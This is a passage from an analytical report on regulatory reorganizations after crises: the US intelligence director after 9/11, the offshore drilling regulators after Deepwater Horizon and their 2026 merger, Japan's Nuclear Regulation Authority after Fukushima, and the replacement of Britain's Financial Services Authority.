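Bush welcomed the 2004 act as creating a strong director with "full budget authority". Loch Johnson, a historian of intelligence, disagrees in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of Tama's book on commissions. He writes that Congress responded to the Defense Department's complaints by stripping the post of meaningful power over budgets and staff. Others criticized the reorganization itself. The judge Richard Posner argued in a 2005 book that the commission and Congress had rushed into it. John Brennan,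 who had led the counterterrorism center, wrote that year that the attempt to transform the agencies was harming national security.

Tama replies to Johnson that the director, though weaker than the commission wanted, has played an important part in getting agencies to cooperate and share information. Neither offers a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

There is little evidence that speed caused the weakness. The Pentagon's allies would have defended its authority over military intelligence under a slower timetable too, and the pressure on them would probably have faded. The political scientist Amy Zegart studied twelve major commissions and task forces that examined intelligence and counterterrorism between 1991 and the attacks. Most reached much the same conclusions about the need for reorganization, but those conclusions led to little change. The likely alternative to a weak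 director in 2004 was therefore no director, although a longer debate might have produced a better design.

In June 2026 President Donald Trump said he might want to abolish the office, according to CBS News' *Trump says he wants Bill Pulte to "start the process"* (2026). That would require an act of Congress, but cutting staff did not. Later that month Bill Pulte, the acting director, removed roughly 50 people in less than a week, according to *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

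### Comparison with other commissions

A single success can't show which of these advantages mattered. Tama (2011), in *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, compared all 51 US national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. He checked whether the government at least partly adopted their main recommendations within two years. He also interviewed 209 people, mostly commission members, staff and officials, and asked them to rate a commission's effect on policy from 1 to 5. The 9/11 Commission had the highest score, 4.61. The median was 2.95 and the lowest was 1.33.

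Commissions had more influence if they followed a disaster or scandal, were created by the executive branch, or had a narrow mandate. According to FDD's summary of the results, about half the recommendations of executive commissions formed after a crisis were adopted, compared with about 31 percent for commissions formed without a crisis.

The 9/11 Commission followed a crisis, but Congress created it and gave it a very broad mandate, so it met only one of the three conditions for a successful commission. Tama attributes its success to the scale of the attack, the unity of its members and their persistent lobbying. This explanation is plausible, but he developed it knowing that the commission had succeeded.

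The wider sample of commissions offers some evidence that unanimity helps get recommendations adopted. Tama reports in Just Security's *How a January 6 Commission Can Succeed* that commissions with unanimous reports get about half of their most important recommendations adopted, and those with dissents about a third. But commissioners probably find it easiest to agree on proposals that Congress would also find easy to accept, so the gap may overstate the effect of unanimity.

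The evidence that a crisis matters is stronger, because the same proposal fared very differently before and after the September 11 attacks. In January 2001 a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned of an attack on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency. The press and the new administration largely ignored it. After the attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill based on the proposal, and in November 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, with some 180,000 employees.

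A crisis can also give influence to a commission that a president appoints mainly to avoid blame. In 2004 Bush created one to investigate the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons, largely to relieve political pressure before the election. Its report led him to reorganize parts of the FBI and the Justice Department over the objections of senior officials. Several officials told Tama that the reorganization would not have happened without the commission.

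Tama's scores are rough. Johnson notes that some are based on only two interviews and that the median is six. A commission on terrorism that reported in 2000 scored 3.08, although the government adopted none of its main proposals over the following year and a half. A 1990s commission on intelligence, on which Johnson worked, scored only 2.78, although he credits it with many quiet improvements. Tama also counts a recommendation as a success once the government adopts it, whether or not it works. He defends this by arguing that most commissions have disbanded by the time anyone carries out their advice. Zegart reached a gloomier conclusion partly because she used a stricter test, counting advice as a success only if agencies implemented it.

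The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created in 2009 to investigate the 2008 crash, looks like the reverse of the 9/11 Commission. Democratic leaders chose six of its members and Republican leaders four, so the Democratic appointees could approve a report without Republican support. They did, and all four Republican appointees dissented, according to a commentary in The Hill. The report came out in January 2011, six months after President Barack Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main law passed in response to the crisis.

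Even a report signed by all ten members would have come too late to shape that law, because Congress had set the commission's deadline for December 2010, by which time the act was already in force. Congress had also asked the commission to explain the causes of the crisis, not to recommend legislation. Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency while the bill was going through and needed only a few Republican votes in the Senate, so they had less use for a bipartisan report than the sponsors of the 2004 act did.

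## Offshore drilling regulators: split after Deepwater Horizon, merged again in 2026

The Deepwater Horizon explosion on April 20, 2010, killed 11 workers, and more than 4 million barrels of oil escaped from BP's Macondo well into the Gulf of Mexico. The commission that investigated the disaster had much more success with the executive branch than with Congress. The Interior Department broke up its offshore regulator and issued stricter safety rules, but Congress never wrote the new structure into law. In July 2026 Interior reunited most of the old agency by order but kept the safety rules in force.

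### One agency with conflicting jobs

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982. The agency leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from the leases and regulated safety on the rigs. President Obama set up the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling a month after the explosion, and it concluded that these jobs conflicted. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes its finding that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from the start.

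The commission said MMS tended to put development ahead of safety because politicians wanted lease revenue and companies wanted faster permits. Under several administrations, the agency tried to require companies to run a safety and environmental management system (SEMS), a documented program for controlling the risks of all their operations, including contractors' work. Industry opposition delayed the requirement until after the blowout. MMS also abandoned a plan to collect more data on offshore incidents because the White House budget office agreed with companies that it would cost too much.

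The commission's co-chairs were Bob Graham, a former Democratic senator, and William Reilly, who had run the Environmental Protection Agency under a Republican president. Graham and Reilly (2011), in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*, told a House committee that the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling among its peers but the lowest reporting of injuries. They took this as a sign that companies were under-reporting injuries. The pattern suggests weak regulation, but it doesn't show that the conflict of interest caused it. MMS was also short of money and technical expertise, which could have produced the same failings.

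A later review, the National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023), reports no compelling evidence that MMS or the safety bureau that followed it acted inappropriately in overseeing the industry. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because an agency under pressure to promote drilling can end up with weak rules even if its officials apply them honestly.

### Three offices in place of one

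Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the breakup of the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in May 2010, and in June the department temporarily renamed it BOEMRE. On October 1, 2010, revenue collection moved to a new Office of Natural Resources Revenue. On October 1, 2011, the department divided the rest into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE).

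| Task | Before the breakup | October 2011 to July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leasing and environmental review | MMS | BOEM | Marine Minerals Administration |
| Safety inspection and enforcement | MMS | BSEE | Marine Minerals Administration |
| Revenue collection | MMS | Office of Natural Resources Revenue | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |

In *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026), Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, said that before the split, offshore safety largely came up at the department's top meetings only after an incident. Once safety had its own bureau, he said, a safety official automatically attended the regular meetings.

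Congress also raised the budget of the programs that became BSEE by more than 36 percent for fiscal 2012, and the bureau then increased its inspections in the Gulf by about 15 percent. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the new structure rather than the larger budget.

The commission called the reorganization a significant improvement but did not think it went far enough. Both bureaus still belonged to a department that wanted production and lease revenue.

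### What Congress did with the recommendations

The commission wanted Congress to create a safety authority. It would be part of the Interior Department, but its head would serve a fixed term spanning more than one presidency. Graham and Reilly told the House committee that legislation was the most effective way to protect the authority from politics.

The table lists the commission's main requests to Congress and what happened to each. Most entries come from two report cards that the former commissioners published, Oil Spill Commission Action's *Assessing Progress* (2012) and *Assessing Progress* (2013).

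| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| An independent safety authority | No act; Congress did not codify Interior's split either |
| Fees from industry to pay for all offshore regulation | Higher inspection fees, but no dedicated funding by 2013 |
| A much higher limit on liability for spills | Still $75 million in April 2013 |
| Larger payouts from the federal oil spill fund | No change by April 2013 |
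| Protection for offshore whistleblowers | No improvement by the National Academies' 2023 review |
| A formal role in leasing for the government's ocean scientists | No act by April 2012, but Interior signed an agreement with their agency |
| 80 percent of water pollution penalties for restoring the Gulf | Enacted in June 2012 as the RESTORE Act |

The liability limit affects how much a company has to fear from a spill. It does not apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety regulation. BP ignored the limit and put $20 billion in escrow for victims, but a smaller company might have gone bankrupt before paying for the damage. Graham and Reilly acknowledged that a much higher limit could drive competent smaller companies out of the market. Members of Congress introduced bills to raise the limit, but none passed in the first three years after the spill.

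Congress came closest to broad reform in 2010, before the oil spill commission had reported, when the House passed H.R. 3534. The bill contained many of the changes the commission later recommended, but the Senate took no action on it. The commission published its report in January 2011, just after Republicans had taken control of the House. The new House passed bills that moved in the opposite direction, including requirements to lease large offshore areas without what the former commissioners considered adequate review. The 9/11 Commission, by contrast, had reported while both parties were competing to endorse its advice.

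Unlike the failed proposals, the RESTORE Act sent money to the Gulf states, mostly by formula, and let them spend some of it on economic development. It did nothing to make drilling safer. Members of Congress from the region therefore had a strong reason to support it, whatever they thought of offshore regulation.

Like the 9/11 commissioners, the oil spill commissioners kept working as a private group and graded the response. In the first year they gave the administration a B, the industry a C+ and Congress a D (Los Angeles Times, *Congress falls short on oil spill safety, panel says*, 2012). A year later the administration still had a B, while the industry had risen to a B− and Congress to a D+ (Efstathiou, in *Panel Report Card*). Congress's grade rose because of the RESTORE Act.

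The industry's grade is less informative. The commissioners marked companies down in 2012 because of three spills around the world in the previous year, and marked them up in 2013 partly because there had been no major ones. A year is far too short to judge a change in the risk of rare accidents. The new rules and equipment the commissioners described, such as systems for capping a deepwater well, which did not exist at the time of the spill, are better evidence for their 2013 statement that drilling had become "much safer".

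Congress did not revisit the regulator's structure. *Offshore-Drilling Safety Gets an F*, from the environmental group NRDC, noted that five years after the spill Congress had still not made the safety bureau independent.

### Rules under existing law

Interior issued the SEMS rule in October 2010 without a new act. The National Academies consider it potentially the most significant safety reform after the disaster. A later rule added requirements and made companies hire accredited outside auditors instead of using their own staff.

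Experts disagreed about that change. In 2012, a National Academies committee had advised BSEE to rely on trained company auditors who did not work at the facility under review, because managers would be more likely to act on findings they regarded as their own. BSEE chose outside auditors, presumably because the public would trust them more. According to the 2023 review, both approaches have advantages, but having certified, independent audits at all matters more than which approach is used.

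The main well control rule took much longer, and BSEE did not issue it until 2016. Investigators agreed that the blowout preventer, the equipment that should have sealed the Macondo well, had failed. The rule required more capable blowout preventers, better well design and a minimum safety margin for drilling. It also set time limits for testing equipment and required companies to report failures and, in certain circumstances, to monitor wells remotely in real time.

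BSEE revised the rule in 2019, during the first Trump administration. Companies could now ask the bureau to waive the standard drilling margin or the remote monitoring in some circumstances. The National Academies judged that the revision left the important safety reforms in place. In 2018 BSEE had also loosened a 2016 rule on production equipment by no longer requiring a third party to verify that the equipment could withstand the most extreme conditions it might face.

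The third round of SEMS audits, ten years after the disaster, showed companies making progress, but the National Academies still found commitment to the system "uneven across the industry". Auditors can more easily check whether a company has the required procedures than whether its workers feel free to stop a dangerous job.

The lack of legislation matters most for offshore workers who report safety lapses. The commission had asked Congress to protect them, and BSEE told the National Academies that stronger protection would require an act of Congress. The government funds SafeOCS, a confidential program that collects safety data. By July 2022, companies that produce 92 percent of offshore output were contributing to its voluntary scheme, but they were a small share of all operators and contractors, and workers rarely reported to it directly. The government modeled SafeOCS on an aviation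 program that receives about 100,000 reports a year and gives people legal protection when they report their own mistakes. Aviation is also a much larger industry, so the difference in protection can't explain the whole gap in reporting.

### The 2026 order

Trump's first interior secretary, Ryan Zinke, publicly considered reuniting the bureaus in 2017. Doug Burgum announced the merger in April 2026 and signed Secretary's Order 3451 on July 10, creating the Marine Minerals Administration. James Noe, an energy industry lobbyist, told Northey and Stevenson that oil companies had not pushed for the merger and that the main motive was efficiency, as the government prepared to regulate seabed mining for the first time.

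Burgum relied on his authority under the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, the main law on offshore leasing, and a 1950 reorganization plan for the department. The two bureaus existed only by order, so no act had to be repealed. Senator Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, accused him of ignoring the law by failing to notify Congress in advance, but the merger did not need congressional approval.

In the order, the Department of the Interior argues that reviews of the disaster found that its root causes were mainly "operational failures by companies and operators", not the organization of MMS. It adds that having two bureaus meant duplicate executives, computer systems and support staff, and made coordination harder.

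The first argument is partly right. Graham and Reilly traced most of the mistakes at Macondo to bad management by BP, its cement contractor Halliburton and the rig's owner, Transocean. But they also testified that federal rules had not addressed several key causes. For example, no rule covered how to conduct or interpret the pressure test that should have warned the crew of a failed cement seal. The commission thought the regulator's structure had contributed to such gaps and called for fundamental reform of that structure. Even if the companies were entirely to blame, that would not show which kind of regulator is most likely to prevent another blowout.

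The order also accepts part of the case for separation by keeping revenue collection in its own office, under a different assistant secretary, to avoid conflicts of interest. The merger therefore did not fully recreate MMS, although it put leasing and safety enforcement under one director again.

The order lists SEMS, well control and blowout preventer standards, and "expanded inspection capacity" among the reforms that remain in force. Inspection capacity is a weaker safeguard than the others. A regulation can require a company to test its equipment, but the number of inspectors who check depends on each year's budget.

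### Fewer staff and more work

The two bureaus had about 1,500 full-time staff at one point under the Biden administration and about 1,000 by April 2026. The Trump administration proposed cutting that to 874. A 2025 law required more lease sales in the Gulf and five more off Alaska by 2032, after five Alaskan sales in the previous 20 years. BSEE's top safety regulator in Alaska wrote in a public comment that cuts had left his office "below sustainable levels". The administration put him on leave after the press reported his comment.

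Critics fear that leasing will crowd out safety again. Juliette Kayyem, who helped direct the federal response to the spill, told Northey and Stevenson that the push to issue licenses "starts to overwhelm" when one agency handles both leasing and safety. She also rejected efficiency as an aim because safety rules exist to slow dangerous work down. The commission's lead investigator called the plan "exceedingly reckless", according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026).

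Cruickshank is less worried. He thinks a merged agency can make safety a high priority if its managers want to, though a separate bureau made this easier. Interior could also move staff from offshore wind, which the administration opposes, to oil and gas. The extra lease sales will create little work unless companies want to drill. Burgum told a hearing in May that he wanted "more inspectors", and his order gives the new agency's director a year to report on steps to expand the inspection program. That report will be a better test of his intentions than the merger.

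On July 8, two days before Burgum signed the order, senior Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate the merger. GAO confirmed the request and said it was deciding whether to take it up. *Offshore Oil and Gas*, a separate GAO audit of oil spill preparations published in December 2026, found that Interior had been carrying out fewer oversight activities since 2019, partly because it had fewer staff. BSEE had met its target for the most valuable unannounced spill exercises only once in seven years. Much of this decline happened while safety still had its own bureau, so the merger can't have caused it.

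The merged agency has moved quickly on development, completing its first sale of a seabed mining lease area by November 2026 (The Maritime Executive, *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per*, 2026). Its acting director, Matt Giacona, had left by then. Patteson (2026), in *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*, reported in August that he was joining Halliburton, one of the three companies the commission had blamed for the blowout. The move will not reassure people who think the regulator is too close to the industry, though it is not clear evidence of how he ran the agency.

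### Why the rules outlasted the bureaus

The separate bureaus lasted almost 15 years, including all of Trump's first term, so a reorganization by order is not necessarily short-lived. If Congress had created the independent authority that the commission wanted, Burgum would have needed votes in both chambers to undo it. A statute would not have protected the staff, though, because Congress and the administration could still have cut the budget.

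The rules have proved harder to remove, but companies have obtained changes to them. The Department of the Interior promised "No Regulatory Rollbacks" on its web page about the merger, *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*. Less than four weeks after Burgum signed the order, the department announced the new agency's proposal to loosen the Arctic drilling rules. The promise is literally accurate, since the merger itself changed no rule, but it offers little assurance about what the rules will require in a few years.

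The formal procedure for changing rules can also keep bad rules in place. Interior's regulations on oil spill response plans date from 1997, and GAO found them badly out of date. BSEE began trying to update them soon after it was created in 2011. In May 2026, its proposal to incorporate the lessons of Deepwater Horizon was still stalled inside the department.

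## Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactor cores melted. Fifteen months later the Diet, Japan's parliament, voted to replace the agency that had regulated the plant with a new Nuclear Regulation Authority. This reorganization was made through legislation, whereas the American offshore regulator was split by order. The Diet also gave the new authority power to impose expensive new duties on existing plants. The authority has used that power often, though it still depends heavily on what companies tell it.

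### The agency inside the ministry

Until 2012, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's reactors. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power.

In October 2011 the National Diet of Japan created a commission to investigate the accident, the first independent commission in its constitutional history. The commission's ten members heard from 1,167 people. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). It also found "regulatory capture", in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to oversee.

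The commission found that NISA had told companies they did not need to consider a total loss of power at a plant, then asked them to write the justification. NISA also told them to check their plants against earthquake guidelines issued in 2006. The official deadline was June 2009, but TEPCO privately moved its own to January 2016. By the time of the earthquake, TEPCO had made none of the required reinforcements to the three reactors that later melted down.

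Measures against severe accidents had been voluntary from the start. When regulators began to favor compulsory rules in 2010, the power companies lobbied through their trade association to delay them, because they wanted to avoid lawsuits and any duty to modify reactors already running.

NISA ignored several requests for the documents about power loss, and the commission had to use its legal powers to get them. The documents are much better evidence about the accident than the claim by the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, that its fundamental causes lay in Japanese habits such as obedience and insularity. His claim is hard to test, and if it were right, a new agency staffed by the same kind of people would presumably have the same faults.

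### What the Diet enacted in 2012

The commission warned that changing the names of institutions would solve nothing, and listed conditions for a new regulator. But the Diet passed the act on June 20, 2012, two weeks before the commission reported, so the report can't have caused the reorganization. The commission's conditions are still a useful standard for judging the law.

| What the commission wanted | What the 2012 legislation provided |
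|---|---|
| Independence from nuclear operators and promoters | Members exercise their authority independently, and the regulator moved from METI to the Environment Ministry |
| The Diet makes the final choice of members | The prime minister chooses, with the consent of both houses |
| Staff never return to ministries that promote nuclear power | A ban on such returns, with exceptions in the first five years |
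| Public minutes of all negotiations with operators and promoters | A general duty to disclose information |
| Rules for updating old reactors | Power to apply new standards to existing plants |

The rule on returning staff mattered because most of the authority's first employees came from NISA. Without the rule, officials might have hesitated to anger a ministry where they expected to work again.

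The act that founded the Nuclear Regulation Authority gives it a chairman and four commissioners, who serve five-year terms and decide by majority vote. Nobody employed by a nuclear company or its trade association may be a member. The prime minister can dismiss a member for misconduct or incapacity, but only with the consent of both houses of the Diet, and the act does not list an unpopular decision as a ground for dismissal.

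The Diet also amended the law on reactor safety. NucNet's *Japan approves bill to establish new regulator* describes the two main changes. One was backfitting, or applying new safety rules to plants approved under older ones. The other limited a reactor's life to 40 years, with a possible extension of up to 20 years.

### How the authority has used its powers

New safety standards took effect on July 8, 2013, and every reactor must pass a review against them before restarting. The table shows the status, on August 7, 2026, of the 33 reactors that companies have built and not retired. It draws on *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026) from the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), an industry body.

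| Status | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Company has applied for a review | 25 |
| Approved | 18 |
| Approved and back in commercial operation | 15 |
| Refused | 1 |
| Still under review | 6 |

Companies have also applied for reviews of two reactors still under construction. Between 2015 and 2019 they retired 11 reactors outside Fukushima Prefecture without seeking a review. The cost of upgrading old plants was probably a large part of the reason, so backfitting may have had some of its greatest effects on reactors the authority never examined.

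The standards require a backup facility from which staff could control a reactor's cooling after a terrorist attack, such as a deliberate aircraft crash. Companies have five years to build it after the authority approves their main construction plan. In April 2019, after several companies said they would be late, the authority decided to stop any reactor that missed its deadline.

Kyushu Electric shut down Sendai 1 in March 2020 and Sendai 2 in May. Their backup facilities became available that November and December. Kansai Electric's Mihama 3 stopped in October 2021, three months after returning to commercial operation, and its backup facility was not available until the following July. By contrast, NISA, the previous regulator, had let TEPCO postpone its earthquake work for years without stopping a reactor.

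In April 2021 the Nuclear Regulation Authority barred TEPCO from moving fuel at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, which made it impossible to start a reactor there. A worker had used a colleague's identity card to enter a control room, and equipment for detecting intruders had been out of order. The ban lasted until December 2023 and covered two reactors that had passed the authority's safety review in 2017. One of them, Unit 6, returned to commercial operation on April 16, 2026. It was TEPCO's first restart since the Fukushima accident, according to the American Nuclear Society's *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident*.

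In November 2024 the Nuclear Regulation Authority refused an application for the first time, for Japan Atomic Power's Tsuruga 2 reactor. The authority's *Convention on Nuclear Safety National Report of Japan* (2025) explains that nobody could rule out a connection between a fault on the site and a fracture zone directly beneath the reactor building. The burden of proving the site safe therefore fell on the company. The review had taken nine years, partly because the authority suspended it after discovering that the company had rewritten drilling records.

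### Hamaoka and the problem of operators' data

The authority did not detect a more extensive deception by Chubu Electric, which had been giving it false information about the Hamaoka plant for years. Hamaoka stands above the expected source of a major earthquake, so its safety review depended heavily on the estimate of the strongest shaking the plant might have to withstand.

Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) describes the main method of deception. Chubu told the authority that it had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves and used the one closest to the average, but employees had first picked the wave they wanted, then chosen 19 others that made it look average. For example, if typical simulations gave a shaking strength of 1,000, staff could pick a wave of 800 and submit it with 19 others that averaged close to 800. Someone who saw only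 those 20 would have little reason to suspect manipulation.

A committee of outside lawyers appointed by Chubu found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. The records for the other 17 were too thin to judge. According to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026), the falsification began by 2012, and staff felt under pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart. Senior managers dismissed concerns that employees raised in 2019 and 2021.

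Chubu admitted the problem in January 2026, nearly 12 years after its first application. In September its president and chairman announced their resignations, and the company withdrew its applications for both reactors. The authority's secretariat has since put the violation in the most serious of four categories, and a penalty is likely by the end of the year, according to *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (张, 2026), which cites Japanese media.

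The authority had not independently repeated Chubu's calculations, and discovered the fraud only after a tip. Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of the Diet, raised this at a committee hearing on November 24. He said the lawyers' report showed that the people involved had feared such a cross-check most, and that some of the fraud would not have happened if the authority had done one. The authority's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, replied that it was considering a requirement that companies keep important data traceable, but would not run cross-checks. The Communist Party's newspaper, しんぶん赤旗, reported the exchange in *規制委が独自解析を/浜岡データ不正 辰巳議員要求/規制委は実施否定* (2026).

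The newspaper naturally favors its own party's member in its account of the argument. But Tatsumi was relying on a report that Chubu had commissioned, and its writers had no obvious reason to exaggerate the value of cross-checks. Traceable data would help an inspector who already suspected something, but it would do less to deter a company that expected nobody to check. The authority could limit itself to repeating the few calculations that matter most to a plant's design, chosen without warning. Even that would take experts' time, and the companies already complain that reviews take too long.

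### Complaints about delay and evacuation

The Japan Times partly blames lengthy regulatory checks for the fact that fewer than half of Japan's operable reactors have restarted. According to JAIF's dates, the 18 approved reactors waited a median of three and a half years between application and the authority's main approval, ranging from 13 months for Takahama 1 and 2 to 12 years for Tomari 3. These figures understate the delays because they omit reactors still waiting, including two more at Tomari whose owner applied in July 2013.

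The 15 restarted reactors returned to commercial operation a median of a year and a half after approval. Five took more than four and a half years, and Takahama 1 and 2, which had the quickest reviews, took more than seven. During this time, companies had to build the upgrades and win local consent, but they also needed the authority to approve detailed plans and carry out inspections. The authority is therefore also responsible for some of the delay after approval, though the dates don't show how much.

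The authority replies that it tries to make reviews efficient. It holds them in public and gives the company a list of unresolved issues after each meeting. The Tsuruga case also shows that a company can cause delay by supplying unreliable evidence. This defense is weaker for Tomari 3, because 12 years is a long time to settle whether a modern reactor is safe, whoever was at fault. But if the authority had approved Hamaoka quickly, the plant might have been running for years with an approval based on falsified earthquake data.

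Other critics say the reviews leave out evacuation. In 2011 only a fifth of residents in the town hosting Fukushima Daiichi knew about the accident when the government ordered the first evacuation. Sixty patients from hospitals and nursing homes died that March from complications related to the evacuation. Yet the authority can approve a reactor without approving an evacuation plan for nearby residents. It approved Tokai 2, northeast of Tokyo, in 2018. In March 2021 a district court barred the reactor from operating because of inadequate evacuation plans for the more than 900,000 people living within 30 kilometers.

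The authority says in its defense that local governments are responsible for evacuation plans, while it writes technical guidelines for emergencies. The Diet commission similarly recommended that national and local governments take responsibility for the response outside a plant. But it did not say that a reactor should start before those governments had a workable plan. Local consent is customary before a restart but not legally binding, so Japanese law leaves a gap that the authority cannot close by reviewing reactors more carefully.

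### The reactor-life limit and the split vote

In May 2023 the Diet moved the limit on reactor life from the nuclear safety law to the electricity business law. METI, the ministry that promotes nuclear power, now decides whether a reactor may run beyond 40 years. The 60-year maximum remains, but time that a reactor spent shut down for reasons such as safety reviews or court orders no longer counts toward it. A reactor that stood idle for 12 years for these reasons could run until it was 72.

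The authority had said in 2020 that how long Japan used its reactors was a question of policy, not of safety regulation, and Yamanaka repeated this argument to defend the change. Eco-Business' *Limitation of nuclear reactor operation to 40 years as general rule* reports that the government announced the limit in January 2012 as part of a new policy on nuclear safety regulation, which counts against this argument. The engineering evidence is more mixed, since radiation damage to a reactor vessel largely stops during a shutdown but concrete and cables continue to age.

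Under the replacement system, the authority examines a reactor's deterioration after 30 years of operation and at least every ten years after that. The company cannot keep running the reactor unless the authority approves its plan for managing aging. Supporters could reasonably call these checks stricter, because they begin ten years earlier and continue for the rest of the reactor's life. The old limit set a final date that did not depend on anyone's technical judgment, although it had not closed any reactor whose owner applied for an extension. The authority eventually approved all eight applications.

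The authority's members failed to agree on the new system on February 8, 2023, and approved it five days later by four votes to one. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted against it, arguing that no new scientific or technical finding justified the change and that it would not improve safety. He also objected that a long, strict review would now let a reactor run to a greater age. Tomoyuki Sugiyama voted in favor but complained that the discussion had been rushed to meet an outside deadline.

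A public dissent is some evidence of independence, because a ministry's safety agency would normally settle such a disagreement in private. The secretariat's private contact with METI is more worrying. In December 2022 the secretariat admitted that its officials had been meeting METI officials about the proposed change since July, before the members took it up in public. The Diet commission had wanted public minutes of this kind of contact, but the 2012 act did not specifically require them.

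The act did prevent METI from taking over the limit by order. The government had to put a bill before the Diet and defend it while one of the country's five nuclear regulators openly opposed it, but the government had the votes to pass it. The authority can still stop an aging reactor by rejecting its management plan, but JAIF's table lists approved plans for at least twelve reactors and no refusals.

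## Abolition of Britain's Financial Services Authority after 2008

After the banking crisis of 2007–08, Britain replaced its main financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which had supervised everything from global banks to small insurance brokers. Two regulators and a new committee took over its work in April 2013 under a 2012 act. Like Japan's change of nuclear regulator, this reorganization was made by statute. But much of what made British banks safer came from other laws and international rules, and some of it began while the FSA still existed.

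### Two failed banks

From 1997 the FSA, the Bank of England and the Treasury shared responsibility for financial stability under the "tripartite" system. The FSA regulated individual firms, the Bank was supposed to protect the system as a whole, and the Treasury was responsible for public money. HM Treasury's *Post Legislative Scrutiny* (2021), an assessment of the post-2008 reforms, says that no institution had the authority or powers to oversee the whole system. The Bank lacked the tools for its role, and the Treasury had no clear responsibility for dealing with a crisis.

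The first test was Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets. On September 13, 2007, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Customers lined up outside its branches the next day, in the first run on a British bank since Victorian times. In its *Fifth Report*, the House of Commons Treasury Committee mainly blamed the bank's directors, but also found that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty. The three authorities had no clear leader and had not planned how to announce the government guarantee that eventually stopped the run. Even so, the committee advised against dismantling the tripartite system.

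According to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock*, in 2004 the authorities identified gaps in their ability to deal with a failing bank but did not make closing them a priority.

The FSA's internal auditors reviewed its supervision of Northern Rock, and *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) described their findings as a catalogue of basic errors. Three departments had supervised the bank in turn, and the FSA had extended the interval between full risk assessments to three years. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, admitted that the supervision had been unacceptable. But according to *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* (Langton, 2008), he said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome.

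The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) was a much larger failure. The government put £45.5 billion into the bank to prevent its collapse in October 2008. The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) concluded that supervisors had mostly done what their managers expected, but that the whole approach to supervision was flawed. Supervisors relied on assurances from a bank's executives and did little testing of their own. Banks that seemed well run earned a "regulatory dividend" of lighter supervision.

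RBS received this dividend in 2006 and again in October 2007, when it was completing its takeover of ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank. The information RBS had received about ABN AMRO amounted to "two lever arch folders and a CD". At the time, the FSA had the equivalent of four and a half people supervising RBS.

The FSA's board paid little attention to such risks. Between January 2006 and July 2007, only one of the 61 major topics it discussed concerned the soundness of banks. After scandals over unsuitable pensions and mortgages, its agendas focused mainly on how firms treated their customers. Politicians also wanted light regulation. In 2005 Gordon Brown, then the finance minister, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch". When Prime Minister Tony Blair complained about heavy-handed supervision, the FSA's chairman reassured him that only six people supervised HSBC, one of the world's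 largest banks.

Euromoney's *FSA exonerates RBS executives and itself* criticized the FSA for judging its own performance too kindly. The FSA did have an interest in blaming politicians and the opinions of the time. But its staffing figures and board agendas are strong evidence, because they make the FSA look bad.

### The twin peaks model

The coalition government elected in 2010 chose the "twin peaks" model, in which one regulator is responsible for the soundness of financial firms and another for how they treat customers and behave in markets. Australia had used this model since 1998.

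The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms, mainly by checking that they have enough capital to absorb losses and enough cash to meet their debts. It began as a subsidiary of the Bank of England and became fully part of the Bank in 2017. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates conduct across the industry and supervises the soundness of smaller firms.

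The 2012 act also gave the Bank a Financial Policy Committee (FPC) to look for risks to the whole system, such as a boom in risky mortgages that no single lender would notice. The FPC can direct the two regulators to act in areas the Treasury has specified in secondary legislation. In 2015, for example, it used this power to limit how much banks could borrow relative to their capital.

### How much was relabeling

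Critics could, with some justice, call the reform a relabeling. Under the *Financial Services Act 2012* (2012), the FSA "is renamed as the Financial Conduct Authority", so in law the old regulator never ceased to exist. Some 1,099 FSA staff transferred to the Bank and became the core of the PRA, which needed outside recruits only to cover normal turnover.

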